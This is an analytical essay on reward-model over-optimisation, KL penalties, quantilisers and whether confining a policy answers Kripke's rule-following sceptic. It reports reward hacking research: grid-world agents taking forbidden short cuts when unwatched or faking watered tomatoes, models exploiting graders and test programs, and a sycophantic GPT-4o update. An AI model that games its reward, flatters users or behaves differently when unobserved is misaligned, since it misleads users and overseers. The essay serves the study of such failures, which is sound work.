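The constants a and b differ by method and reward model. For best-of-n, the gain starts out proportional to √KL, like the ceiling. It peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

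Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, so the gold reward of policies trained against them peaked higher and at a larger KL. In the best-of-n formula, halving b doubles the height of the peak but quadruples the KL needed to reach it. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold reward, but going through the same data four times didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, and the two peaked at almost the same KL.

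In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) cites later experiments in which best-of-n again won more comparisons than KL-penalised reinforcement learning at the same KL.

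Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in gold reward. The gold reward would therefore grow more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its training data.

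They also tested whether a KL penalty improves the gold reward a policy can attain. In their setting, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, so it acted like stopping the training early. They warned that this result could be especially sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and they didn't know why.

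Later experiments have partly revised this finding. When Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to follow instructions, training with a KL penalty beat training without one at all three model sizes, even with early stopping based on the win rate in training. The penalty must therefore have done more than stop training early. The shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL.

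In Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model both supplies the labels and judges the results, so the experiment can't reveal mistakes in the labels, such as the high score for C, the long and flattering answer. Lambert describes a real case of such a mistake in *Lecture 9*. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything users told it. The update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, but OpenAI soon withdrew it.

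### When no penalty strength works

In the four-answer example, the best KL-penalised policy gets an intended reward of about 1.30, compared with 2 for always giving B, the careful answer. Always giving B requires a divergence of only ln(1/0.28), or 1.27 nats. But a KL-penalised policy trained on the proxy with the same 1.27 nats gets about 0.26, because most of its divergence comes from making D more likely. To keep D rare, the engineer has to set β so high that the policy diverges by only about 0.03 nats. Best-of-6 sampling gets 1.65 with 0.76 nats, because it can't make any answer more than six times as likely. Chi-squared penalties and quantilisers also do better than the KL penalty here, because they limit how much more likely D becomes.

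An engineer who can adjust only the strength of a penalty faces the same dilemma. Let λ be the penalty per unit of distance from the base, however we measure that distance. Suppose the base policy earns a proxy reward of 10, a policy the designers want earns 14 at a distance of 2, and a hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 6. After the penalty, the wanted policy scores higher than the base only if λ is below (14 − 10)/2 = 2, and higher than the hacking policy only if λ is above (30 − 14)/(6 − 2) = 4, so no λ satisfies both conditions. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 12, any λ between 1.6 and 2 would work. If it were closer to the base than the wanted policy and still earned more, no λ would work.

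Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable λ exists in four small grid worlds. In each, they trained a safe policy in a version without the hack, a hacking policy on the proxy reward, and a wanted policy on the true reward. Using the safe policy as the base, they looked for a λ that ranks the wanted policy above the other two. The penalty applied to the situations a policy encounters and the actions it takes, as Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed. The table shows the share of ten random seeds for which a suitable λ existed. "Soft" policies choose actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value. "Greedy" policies take the action with the highest estimated value, except for a 5% chance of a random one.

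| Environment | The hack | Soft, √χ² | Soft, KL | Greedy, √χ² | Greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | pressing a tile that gives unearned points | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | taking a forbidden short cut when nobody is watching | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | using a bucket that makes every tomato look watered | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | flipping a switch that makes rocks look valuable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

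In 12 of the 16 combinations, a suitable λ existed in fewer than half of the seeds. But Opryshko and colleagues only ranked three finished policies and trained none under the penalty. Training might have found another policy that gained something without hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues did train with such a penalty on a tomato-watering task, and their best policy clearly improved on the base. Opryshko and colleagues' results also changed a lot with how the policies randomised their actions. Their study therefore shows that a single penalty strength can fail to separate wanted improvement from hacking, but not how often this happens in practice.

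Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't hold the policy near a base. When the agent gets a surprising reward, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It keeps the experience only if the policy trained with it scores at least as well as the one trained without it, by the agent's current estimate of reward. In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial data free of hacking, and without any, the agent hacked as much as an ordinary one. What the reward means therefore depends on that initial data, from which the agent has to learn an estimate that ranks hacking below honest work.

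### Training without the penalty

Developers of reasoning models have often dropped the KL penalty when training on verifiable rewards. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that this lets models learn more, and that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. He reports that GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use no KL penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as keeping it for stability. Lambert and his collaborators faced a trade-off when developing TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the final recipe has no penalty.

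A policy that is less prone to reward hacking can still do it, as Moya and colleagues showed with their digit puzzle. Lambert also notes in the earlier lecture that models in large-scale training exploit graders and test programs instead of solving the task. Without a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, preventing such hacks depends much more on the verifier.

As agents have begun to use tools over many turns, regularisation has returned in another form. The policy that generates an output often differs slightly from the one that learns from it. The training policy may have been updated while the agent was still working, or the software that generates text may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. The update then relies on inaccurate probabilities. In TMax, the resulting instability grew once an agent took more than 10 turns and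 was absent below 5. Newer methods ignore a token in the update if its probability under the training policy differs too much from its probability under the sampling policy.

Limiting how far each update drifts from the sampling policy makes training more stable, but it doesn't limit the total distance from the original base. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so √KL grew roughly linearly. If each step adds 0.01 to √KL, the first step moves the policy only 0.0001 nats from the base, but 1,000 steps move it 100 nats. Per-step limits therefore don't keep the policy in the region where the labels settle what its reward means.

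### Moving the anchor

Periodically resetting the anchor to the current policy has a similar effect on total distance. If the proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, a round of training at strength β raises the average reward by σ²/β and moves the policy σ²/(2β²) nats from its anchor. The rewards stay normally distributed with the same σ, so the next round can repeat the gain. After k rounds, the total gain is k times as large, while the divergence from the original base is k² times as large. Four rounds of 1 nat each put the policy 16 nats from the original base, though its divergence from the current anchor never exceeds 1 nat.

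The evidence that resets help is mixed. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets produced large improvements on Reddit summaries for three of the four models they tested. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets did better than a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same family trained with a fixed anchor. On general instructions, resets beat the fixed anchor at only one of three sizes. At the largest size, the model trained with resets won 49.2% of comparisons with reference answers, while the model trained with a fixed anchor won 52.8%. Resets also made little difference to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

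Resetting the reference policy can't make the reward model more accurate on a given output. It helps if the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model scores correctly. If the reward model misscores what the policy writes next, the resulting behaviour becomes part of the new reference policy, and staying close to that policy no longer discourages it. Relabelling between rounds reduces this risk because the labels then cover a wider range of outputs.

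### New abilities or sharper old ones

The ceiling would matter less if reinforcement learning only brought out what the base model could already do. Critics took this view around 2023, when they dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer". The superficial alignment hypothesis, from a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, similarly holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly picks a format and tone. Lambert disagrees and points to open recipes such as Tülu 3, where training on preferences improved mathematics and coding as well as chat. But higher scores don't show that the model lacked these skills before, since it may have had them and used them unreliably.

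Lambert's lectures also report newer evidence for both sides. Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate with directions such as "north" and tested it with directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training on worked examples lowered it to 1.3%. The policy trained by reinforcement learning had learned something more general than the answers it practised, though it was already right four times out of five before that training. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) found that of the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest in KL to the starting model, even without an explicit KL penalty. This fits the view that training sharpens existing abilities.

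A more direct test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 99.3% for p = 0.001 and k = 5,000. A trained policy that solves the same problem 90% of the time has moved only 5.9 nats from the base. On the sharpening view, the policy has become reliable at something the base could already do.

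The two views are harder to tell apart when a solution has many parts. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It writes the full solution once in 10 billion attempts. A training run of a million attempts would almost certainly not produce a correct solution, so a reward for complete solutions would have nothing to reinforce. But if training on easier problems first raised the probability of each step to 0.9, the policy would solve the whole problem 35% of the time. Whether this is a new ability depends on whether we count steps or solutions, because the base model could already do each step but had almost no chance of producing the full solution in any realistic number of attempts.

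A distance limit can also prevent a policy from reaching that solution. The change to each step takes about 1.8 nats, or about 17.6 nats for all ten, so a policy with a total limit of 10 nats couldn't make the full change, even with a perfect reward.

### Distance from the base and distance from the labels

Confinement can mean staying near the base policy or staying where the labels are reliable, and these limit a policy's gain differently. Aouad and colleagues separate them in a simple model where each possible response has its own independent, normally distributed reward. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any other. However freely a policy may move, it can do no better than choose the best labelled response that suits the prompt. If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, then

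gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2pM))

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second quantity is 6.4 nats, so the gain is at most 3.6σ. A limit above 6.4 nats doesn't raise this bound, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful limit to only 8.7 nats and the maximum gain to 4.2σ.

Their experiments support the claim of slow growth. As they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold reward on new prompts closely followed the square root of ln M. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation, including when noise had reversed a third of the labels. With the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fit about equally well, so the results are better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula.

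The assumption that rewards are independent is strong, because it implies that a label on one answer gives no information about the same answer with a comma moved. Real reward models generalise, so labels can determine the rewards of many responses that nobody compared. The limit set by the labels may therefore be much further from the base distribution than a count of labelled responses suggests. How far depends on the admissible readings, which the KL divergence doesn't measure.

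A skilled but unusual output can therefore be far from the base and still have a settled reward. Suppose the base model would write a certain kind of short proof once in 100 million attempts, and a reliable program can check every step. The reward for the proof is not in doubt, but writing it every time takes 18.4 nats. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy could write it at most 58% of the time. The same limit would let the policy produce D, the garbled string, every time, because that takes only 9.2 nats.

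## Whether confinement answers the sceptic

If designers can restrict a policy to outputs whose ranking the labels settle, they could argue that Kripke's question about what the reward means no longer matters.

### The case for dissolution

The argument has three premises:

1. Readings of the reward that fit the labels rank outputs differently only outside the settled region.
2. The confined policy produces only outputs inside that region.
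3. If all the readings agree about everything the policy does, nothing depends on which of them is the reward's true meaning.

If all three hold, the designers don't need any further fact that picks out one reading.

The argument's main strength is that designers control which cases arise. Anyone can ask a speaker for any sum, and what she means by "plus" has to cover it. Designers don't have to score every possible string, because they use the reward for one job and can try to arrange that the job never requires a score for D, the garbled string.

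Wittgenstein gives some support for this attitude. In section 85 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he compares a rule to a signpost, which someone could in principle follow in the wrong direction. In section 87, he says that a signpost is in order if it serves its purpose under normal circumstances. An explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, but not every misunderstanding we can imagine. Confinement goes further by trying to keep the circumstances normal. If it keeps the policy away from every case where interpretations of the reward might differ, a strange interpretation that differs only in those cases is no reason to replace the reward.

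Confinement also gives a reason to reject the claim that nothing that can be interpreted in more than one way can guide anyone. The 2022 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article lists this as one of three claims that look plausible but can't all be true. The other two are that what a speaker means by "+" must guide her use of it, and that a state of meaning can be interpreted in more than one way. A reward with two readings can still guide the choice between a plain answer and a careful one if the careful one scores higher on both readings.

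Some philosophers treat vague words similarly, counting a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. A man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line between bald and not bald. Likewise, "B is better than A" could be true even if nothing determines the reward for D.

### Which readings have to agree

The argument works only if the first and third premises concern the same set of readings. Suppose the policy writes a lightly reworded version of B, the careful answer. Under the smoothness assumption used earlier, every admissible reading ranks it above the plain answer A. But another reading, which keeps every labelled score and gives −10 to every answer nobody has compared, fits the labels equally well and ranks the reworded answer below A.

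If this reading counts, the first premise is false of any region large enough to be useful. If the designers exclude it by assuming smoothness, the first premise becomes true by definition, but the conclusion weakens to the claim that nothing depends on which *admissible* reading is true. The excluded readings still differ from the admissible ones on almost everything the policy writes.

Labels on 1,000 reworded answers could give good ordinary evidence for smoothness, but Kripke's sceptic would just start the −10 at the next answer.

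Designers can avoid the smoothness assumption by labelling every output the policy can produce. For example, a customer-service program might choose among 40 fixed replies in each of 50 fixed situations. That gives 39,000 possible comparisons between pairs of replies, which a team of labellers could complete. The program could then look up the preferred reply. The argument for dissolution is therefore strongest in cases like this, where the program doesn't need a reward model that generalises.

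Designers could instead draw the boundary by base probability, which they can compute without choosing a class of readings. But readings can differ on common outputs, such as two equally likely answers to an ambiguous request or two responses that a verifier accepts. If the designers enforce this boundary with a KL penalty, the second premise can also fail, because the penalty may still let the policy write D often.

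Designers can use base probability to choose a region without making assumptions about the reward, but different readings of the reward may still disagree inside it. If they instead define the region as the one where the readings agree, they need assumptions about the reward to find it. An ensemble doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because its architecture and training determine which readings it compares.

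### Rare outputs and repeated steps

Most methods of confinement make outputs outside the region rare but don't eliminate them. The quantiliser with q = 0.3 writes D about once in 3,000 answers. If D is worth −5, this hardly matters, and the quantiliser does better than the base policy. But suppose D's reward is −10,000 under another reading, perhaps because the garbled string is a command that shuts down a hospital's computers. The quantiliser's expected reward is then −1.47, compared with 0.26 for the base policy.

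These two readings differ only about D's reward, but that difference determines whether training improved the policy. The quantiliser is better if D's reward is above −2,600 and worse if it is below. Designers who say that D's reward doesn't matter are assuming that it is above −2,600. This assumption is far easier to defend than an exact score, particularly for a chatbot whose output no machine executes. But it is still a claim about the reward outside the settled region, and confinement was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

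A policy can also leave the region by building on its own outputs. Suppose someone starts with numbers below 57, where plus and quus agree. She adds 40 and 30 and gets 70. If she then adds 8 to that, plus gives 78 and quus gives 5. Similarly, an agent's actions affect the situations it meets next. The region therefore has to be closed under use, meaning that an acceptable action never leads to a situation in which the readings disagree.

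### What counts as the same kind of input

Designers usually describe the region as covering inputs of the same kind as the labelled ones. This description is a rule that they have applied only finitely many times. In section 201 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein states the paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because every one can be made to accord with the rule. In section 215, he considers the reply that at least "the same" is clear, since everything is the same as itself, but this doesn't tell anyone what to count as the same in a second case.

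Nelson Goodman's word "grue" makes the difficulty precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an object as grue if it is green before some time t and blue afterwards. Before t, every green emerald we have examined is also grue. Someone who projects "green" expects emeralds to stay green, while someone who projects "grue" expects them to turn blue. One objection is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied that whether a word's definition has to mention a time depends on which words we start with. If "bleen" means blue before t and green afterwards, a speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards.

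We can construct the same kind of alternative for a measure of similarity. Suppose engineers have checked their measure only on answers of up to 2,000 words. Call two answers "quimilar" if they are similar and neither exceeds 2,000 words, or if at least one does. Quimilarity matches every judgement the engineers have made, but a boundary based on it would admit every answer longer than 2,000 words. The engineers would protest that they meant similarity, just as Kripke's speaker protests that she meant plus.

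Engineers can't solve this by confining the boundary rule to familiar inputs too. They can keep a reward model from ever scoring unfamiliar outputs, but the boundary rule exists to reject those outputs, so how it classifies them matters most. It helps to reject everything the system doesn't positively recognise, because its errors will then mostly be rejections of good answers. But a system that uses quimilarity would positively recognise a 3,000-word garbled string.

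Designers can still build a boundary despite this regress, because a program can compute a distance and block an output without anyone interpreting a rule at that moment. Kripke considered whether a machine could settle what a speaker means in this way. He objected that machines break down, and that we can't call something a breakdown without already knowing what the machine was supposed to compute. The program therefore determines where the boundary is, but not whether it is in the right place. For example, when a crude embedding puts a scrambled copy of B close to B, the software may be working as written.

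### What makes a reading true, and what justifies an answer

Even if the policy stays strictly inside a well-chosen region, the third premise may not answer Kripke's sceptic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this sceptic asks whether anything makes it true that the speaker meant plus, not how she could find out. The designers reply that they can manage without such a fact, but that doesn't contradict the sceptic's claim, which is only that no such fact exists.

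The designers might accept the sceptic's conclusion for D and still call answers inside the region right or wrong, but his argument applies there too. If nothing about the designers determines what D deserves, the sceptic will say that nothing determines the rank of a reworded careful answer either, since nobody has labelled that answer. His argument is limited to answers outside the region only if something rules out deviant readings inside it, and so far only the designers' own assumptions have done so.

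Some philosophers think the sceptic is asking about knowledge after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hannah Ginsborg defends this epistemological interpretation. Confinement comes closer to answering that question, since designers need less knowledge if the policy never produces D. They still need grounds for thinking that the admissible readings include the right one.

Kripke also required an account of why the speaker is justified in answering 125. Two readings may agree on every output in the region for different reasons. Suppose one rewards accuracy and the other rewards signs of accuracy, such as references and careful qualifications. If accurate answers in the region always have these signs and inaccurate ones never do, both readings rank the answers identically. A designer must still choose between them to explain to a user why an answer deserved its score, or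 to extend the region to subjects where false answers come with references. The third premise therefore holds only if the policy's present outputs are all we care about.

Barman and colleagues gave language models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those answers came with a fully correct sequence of steps. Its accuracy fell to 39% with 35-digit numbers. Someone who needed only five-digit sums could ignore how the model reached them, but that would be a mistake for anyone planning to add longer numbers. The errors don't show that the model followed a different rule, though, since people who make mistakes in long sums may still mean addition by "plus".

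### Dispositions

Philosophers have proposed several answers to Kripke, and confinement helps some more than others. Dispositionalists hold that what a speaker means depends on what she would say if asked, so she means plus if she is disposed to answer with the sum. The corresponding view of a reward is that an output deserves whatever rank labellers would give it if they saw it.

One objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for a person to add in a lifetime, so her dispositions can't distinguish plus from a function that differs from it only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a thing can be disposed to behave a certain way in a situation it could never reach. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing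 its nature, but a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. How she would answer with that brain is no evidence of her present dispositions, just as becoming world chess champion with it wouldn't show that she has the potential to do so now.

Confinement removes this difficulty for a reward. At 250 words a minute, a 10-billion-word answer would take 76 years to read without a break, so no labeller is disposed to prefer it to another answer. If the policy is confined to short answers, nobody has to judge one that long. This works because designers can limit which answers a reward is used on, whereas a speaker can't limit which numbers addition applies to.

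Dispositionalism also has trouble with systematic errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she has correctly computed some other function. Similarly, labellers are disposed to prefer C, the long and flattering answer, so on this view C is better. Confinement doesn't help, because C lies inside the settled region.

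Jared Warren has tried to separate errors from meanings by appealing to normal situations. On his account, a speaker means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of situations where nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. This resembles confinement because it relies on dispositions only where they are trustworthy. The encyclopedia's objection is that a clear-headed speaker who answers with the sum might still mean another function and be answering incorrectly, and that probably no description of normal situations could rule this out without mentioning what she means.

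Designers would meet the same problem if they tried to restrict the region to outputs that labellers judge well. They could exclude tired labellers without knowing the intended reward, but to exclude labellers misled by flattery, they would need a view about which answers deserved approval.

"The overwhelming majority" also depends on which cases arise. Labellers misjudge pairs in which C appears against a different kind of answer. These make up about 4% of pairs drawn from the base policy, so labellers choose as the designers intended almost all the time. They make up about 44% of pairs drawn from the quantiliser with q = 0.03. Training has made these pairs common without changing the labellers' dispositions.

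Henry Jackman's version of dispositionalism may do better. He argues that a speaker's meanings depend on all her dispositions together, not on one disposition for each word. A labeller who prefers C may also be disposed to withdraw her approval when someone points out the flattery. Designers could treat the withdrawal as a correction of her original preference, but they would have to decide which disposition takes priority.

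Kripke's main objection was that dispositions describe what a speaker will do, whereas meaning concerns what she should do. Confinement doesn't answer this objection, because agreement among labellers inside a region is also only a fact about what they will do. Ginsborg's *Going on as one ought* (2022) shows how philosophers disagree about the objection. John McDowell and Robert Brandom take the normativity of meaning to rule out reductive accounts, Allan Gibbard and Ralph Wedgwood think it is compatible with them, and others deny that meaning is normative at all. If meaning is not normative, a dispositional account of the reward has to solve only the problem of error.

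### A community's corrections

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, keeps the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means plus. Other people may still say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they withdraw the description if she starts giving bizarre answers. This practice is useful. For example, a customer who asks for five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way she does.

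A reward model could be part of such a practice if labellers kept checking its scores. They would treat it as expressing the intended reward while its scores matched their judgements, and correct it when they didn't. This continuing correction would provide what Kripke's solution requires. Confinement could help by keeping outputs familiar enough for people to judge and by slowing change enough for them to correct the model in time.

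A frozen reward model lacks the continuing correction that a speaker can get from other people. Barman and colleagues make this point about benchmarks, which they call a "frozen record" of judgements, and it also applies to a fixed base policy. A reward model that nobody checks is in the position of Kripke's Robinson Crusoe, who has been alone since birth. If Crusoe feels confident that a blue object is "green", nobody can tell him otherwise. Wittgenstein said of a similar case that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means that we can't talk about "right" here at all.

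Blackburn objects that a community is no better off than Crusoe. Its members' dispositions are finite too, and whatever seems right to all of them will count as right. C illustrates his point, because labellers who all like flattery will not correct it. A wider community may correct it, as when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that users had initially rated well. But if nobody ever objected to C, Kripke's solution would leave no basis for calling it a mistake.

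The solution may also presuppose what it denies, namely that facts determine what complies with a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this objection, which Boghossian and others have developed. A rule such as "say that she means plus if her answers agree with ours" is useful only if people can comply with it or fail to. Without such facts, this rule has no determinate requirements either. Designers would have the same trouble with the rule "keep the reward model while labellers agree with it", since somebody has to decide what counts as agreement in a new case.

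George Wilson offers a different account, in which facts about meaning exist but become settled only over time. This fits cases where a labeller makes a new decision about an output nobody had foreseen. Critics reply that the account threatens to make meaning subjective, because what people say later would determine what they meant earlier.

### Simplicity and naturalness

David Lewis thought the naive answer to Kripke was correct, namely that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and "quadding" means doing something different. He supported this with a theory that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so it is less eligible to be what the speaker means.

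In training, the learner's bias plays a similar role by making readings like quus unlikely. Confinement makes this bias matter less, because the policy uses the reward only for outputs fairly close to the labelled ones. But the bias depends on the network's architecture and training, whereas Lewis needed a ranking of properties that holds regardless of who is learning them. The bias can depart from that ranking, as when a network meant to classify tanks goes by the brightness of the photograph.

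Even an objective preference for simplicity might select the wrong reward. "Prefer whatever labellers like" is a simple rule that fits every choice they made, including their choice of C. The intended reward matches their preferences on most answers but not on flattery, so it looks more like approval with an exception. The deviant reading may be simpler than the intended one here.

Kripke rejected simplicity for other reasons. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses, but his sceptic denies that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. Speakers also don't usually learn what they mean by looking for the simplest explanation of their past behaviour. A designer who sees D can say at once that she never meant to reward garbled strings. Her authority to say so is hard to explain if objective facts about naturalness determine what she meant.

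James Shaw has recently defended a version of Lewis's answer that does not rely on the theory of natural properties. He argues that we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform continuation of our clearly good applications. Regularity and uniformity are ordinary notions, and designers could use them to dismiss quimilarity. The designers would still need to know which past judgements were clearly good, and the labels on C looked good to the people who gave them.

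### Meaning without a further explanation

Non-reductionists deny that we can explain meaning in more basic terms. McDowell argues that the paradox arises from the mistaken assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before it can determine which cases fit it. Once we drop this assumption, nothing needs to exclude quus, because the speaker's understanding of "plus" was never an uninterpreted sign. Boghossian is also sympathetic to treating the content of thoughts as irreducible, but finds this implausible for the meanings of words.

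On this view, the designers' intention can determine that D deserves a low score even though they never thought of D, so there is no sceptical problem for confinement to solve. The remaining task is to make the reward model match what the designers meant, and confinement is a sensible precaution in case it doesn't.

Kripke called this kind of answer desperate because it leaves mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that settles an unlimited number of cases. Boghossian also questions how a rule can guide anyone. If a person has to infer what the rule requires in a particular case, and inference consists in following rules, she must follow another rule to make the inference, and so on without end. Alexander Miller replies that someone with the right training applies the rule directly, without inference.

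A reward model also passes from an output to a score without consulting a further rule. But Miller's account depends on training in a practice that we can describe only by talking about meaning and understanding, so the network's scores don't automatically count as following a rule in this sense. The designers may therefore mean something definite by their reward even if the network that computes it means nothing by it.

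Ginsborg seeks a position between reductionism and non-reductionism. She holds that a person means something by a word if she is disposed to use it in certain ways and takes those uses to be appropriate, without needing a rule that makes them appropriate. A labeller may have this attitude when a careful answer just seems right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a pattern of responses people consider appropriate can still fit more than one interpretation. Restricting the pattern to a region would rule out interpretations that differ only outside it, but not those that differ over new cases inside it.

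### Rule-following in work on AI

Barman and colleagues consider whether machine learning offers a reply to Kripke. A trained language model assigns probabilities to words in contexts that weren't in its training data, much as a speaker has dispositions about sums she has never done. They argue that this doesn't show that the new contexts follow the same pattern as the old ones. An inductive bias can help a model learn a particular rule, but it doesn't establish that the model can learn and follow rules in general.

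They propose testing for two abilities that might take a learner beyond its examples: abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, which applies a fixed procedure to its own results. In one test, models read a word problem, wrote a general formula for the solution and applied that formula to new quantities. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B got 91.6% and 90.2% of 214 new problems right when they solved them directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas. With much larger quantities, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%.

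These tests reveal differences that ordinary accuracy hides, but they don't refute the sceptic. A formula contains signs such as "−", and the sceptic can invent a deviant reading of those too. Barman and colleagues justify abstraction and recursion on practical grounds, arguing that finite experience needs them to support stable rules.

Some philosophers have applied Wittgenstein more directly to AI alignment. They point out that people also need aligning with one another, and that this happens largely through shared training, social life and culture. They argue that more precise instructions help but can't remove every gap, so developers should also train machines in ways that reflect how people apply a rule in practice. Their proposal is closer to the sceptical solution than to confinement, since it tries to teach the machine the practice instead of limiting the cases it encounters.

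Alignment researchers have also explored systems that treat no feedback as final, so that people could correct the system's outputs, its scores and the way it interprets their corrections. One design extends the quantiliser, which needs a scoring function, a trusted distribution and a fraction q. Further quantilisers choose these inputs, others choose the inputs to those, and the designer looks for a point at which adding another level changes nothing. This lets people revise the boundary as well as the reward. However, the result depends on the starting distribution, and in the version proposed so far, a fixed rule still determines how each piece of feedback changes the system.

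None of this work depends on the confinement argument. It addresses how to evaluate, train or correct a system that will face new cases, and it doesn't claim that keeping a policy near its base makes the reward's meaning unimportant.

### Whether people are better placed

A defender of confinement can reply that people are no better placed. Every person learned addition from finitely many examples, and Kripke's sceptic can challenge any fact they cite. We still trust accountants and teachers, so it would be unreasonable to hold a reward model to a standard that no person has met.

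This is a good reply to someone who uses Kripke's argument to show that reward models are defective in a way that people are not, but it doesn't show that confinement answers the sceptic. If people have no answer to him, the comparison shows only that reward models are in the same position. If people do have an answer, it may depend on something that reward models lack.

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) asks how people can intentionally track a property that they can't define. He argues that they do so as a by-product of common human practices: becoming sensitive to instances of the property, acting together, and teaching and learning. Training on labels resembles the first practice. But an ordinary reward model doesn't act jointly with the people who labelled its data, and it can't learn from their objections once training ends. A system that labellers keep correcting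 would be closer to the human case.

People also rarely face as much pressure on the weak points of their rules as reinforcement learning puts on a reward model, so reliability that is adequate for people may be inadequate for a reward. Confinement reduces this difference in pressure by limiting the policy's search.

### Dissolved, relocated or left standing

Confinement plausibly dissolves the sceptical problem only in special cases, such as when the set of outputs is fixed and every comparison between them is labelled. In other cases, designers have to exclude some readings that fit the labels before they can say that the remaining ones agree. They also can't claim that nothing depends on what the reward means if they expect to explain its scores, correct its labels or extend its use.

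Confinement moves part of the problem to the choice of boundary. The designers have to decide whether D belongs with the labelled answers, instead of what reward it should get. This is often an easier question because it needs only a yes or a no, and designers who are unsure can exclude the output, though this loses some good answers. But even if everyone accepts the boundary, the sceptic can still ask what makes the verdict on a new careful answer correct.

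The third verdict, that confinement leaves the sceptic's question unanswered but limits the practical harm of leaving it open, is the best supported. A strict limit on how often the policy can produce D also limits the harm from scoring D wrongly, whether or not any fact determines the right score. To quantify that harm, designers have to assume how bad D could be. They also have to tolerate errors such as C, which confinement doesn't exclude. Within those limits, they can use a reward without answering Kripke, much as people do addition without answering him.
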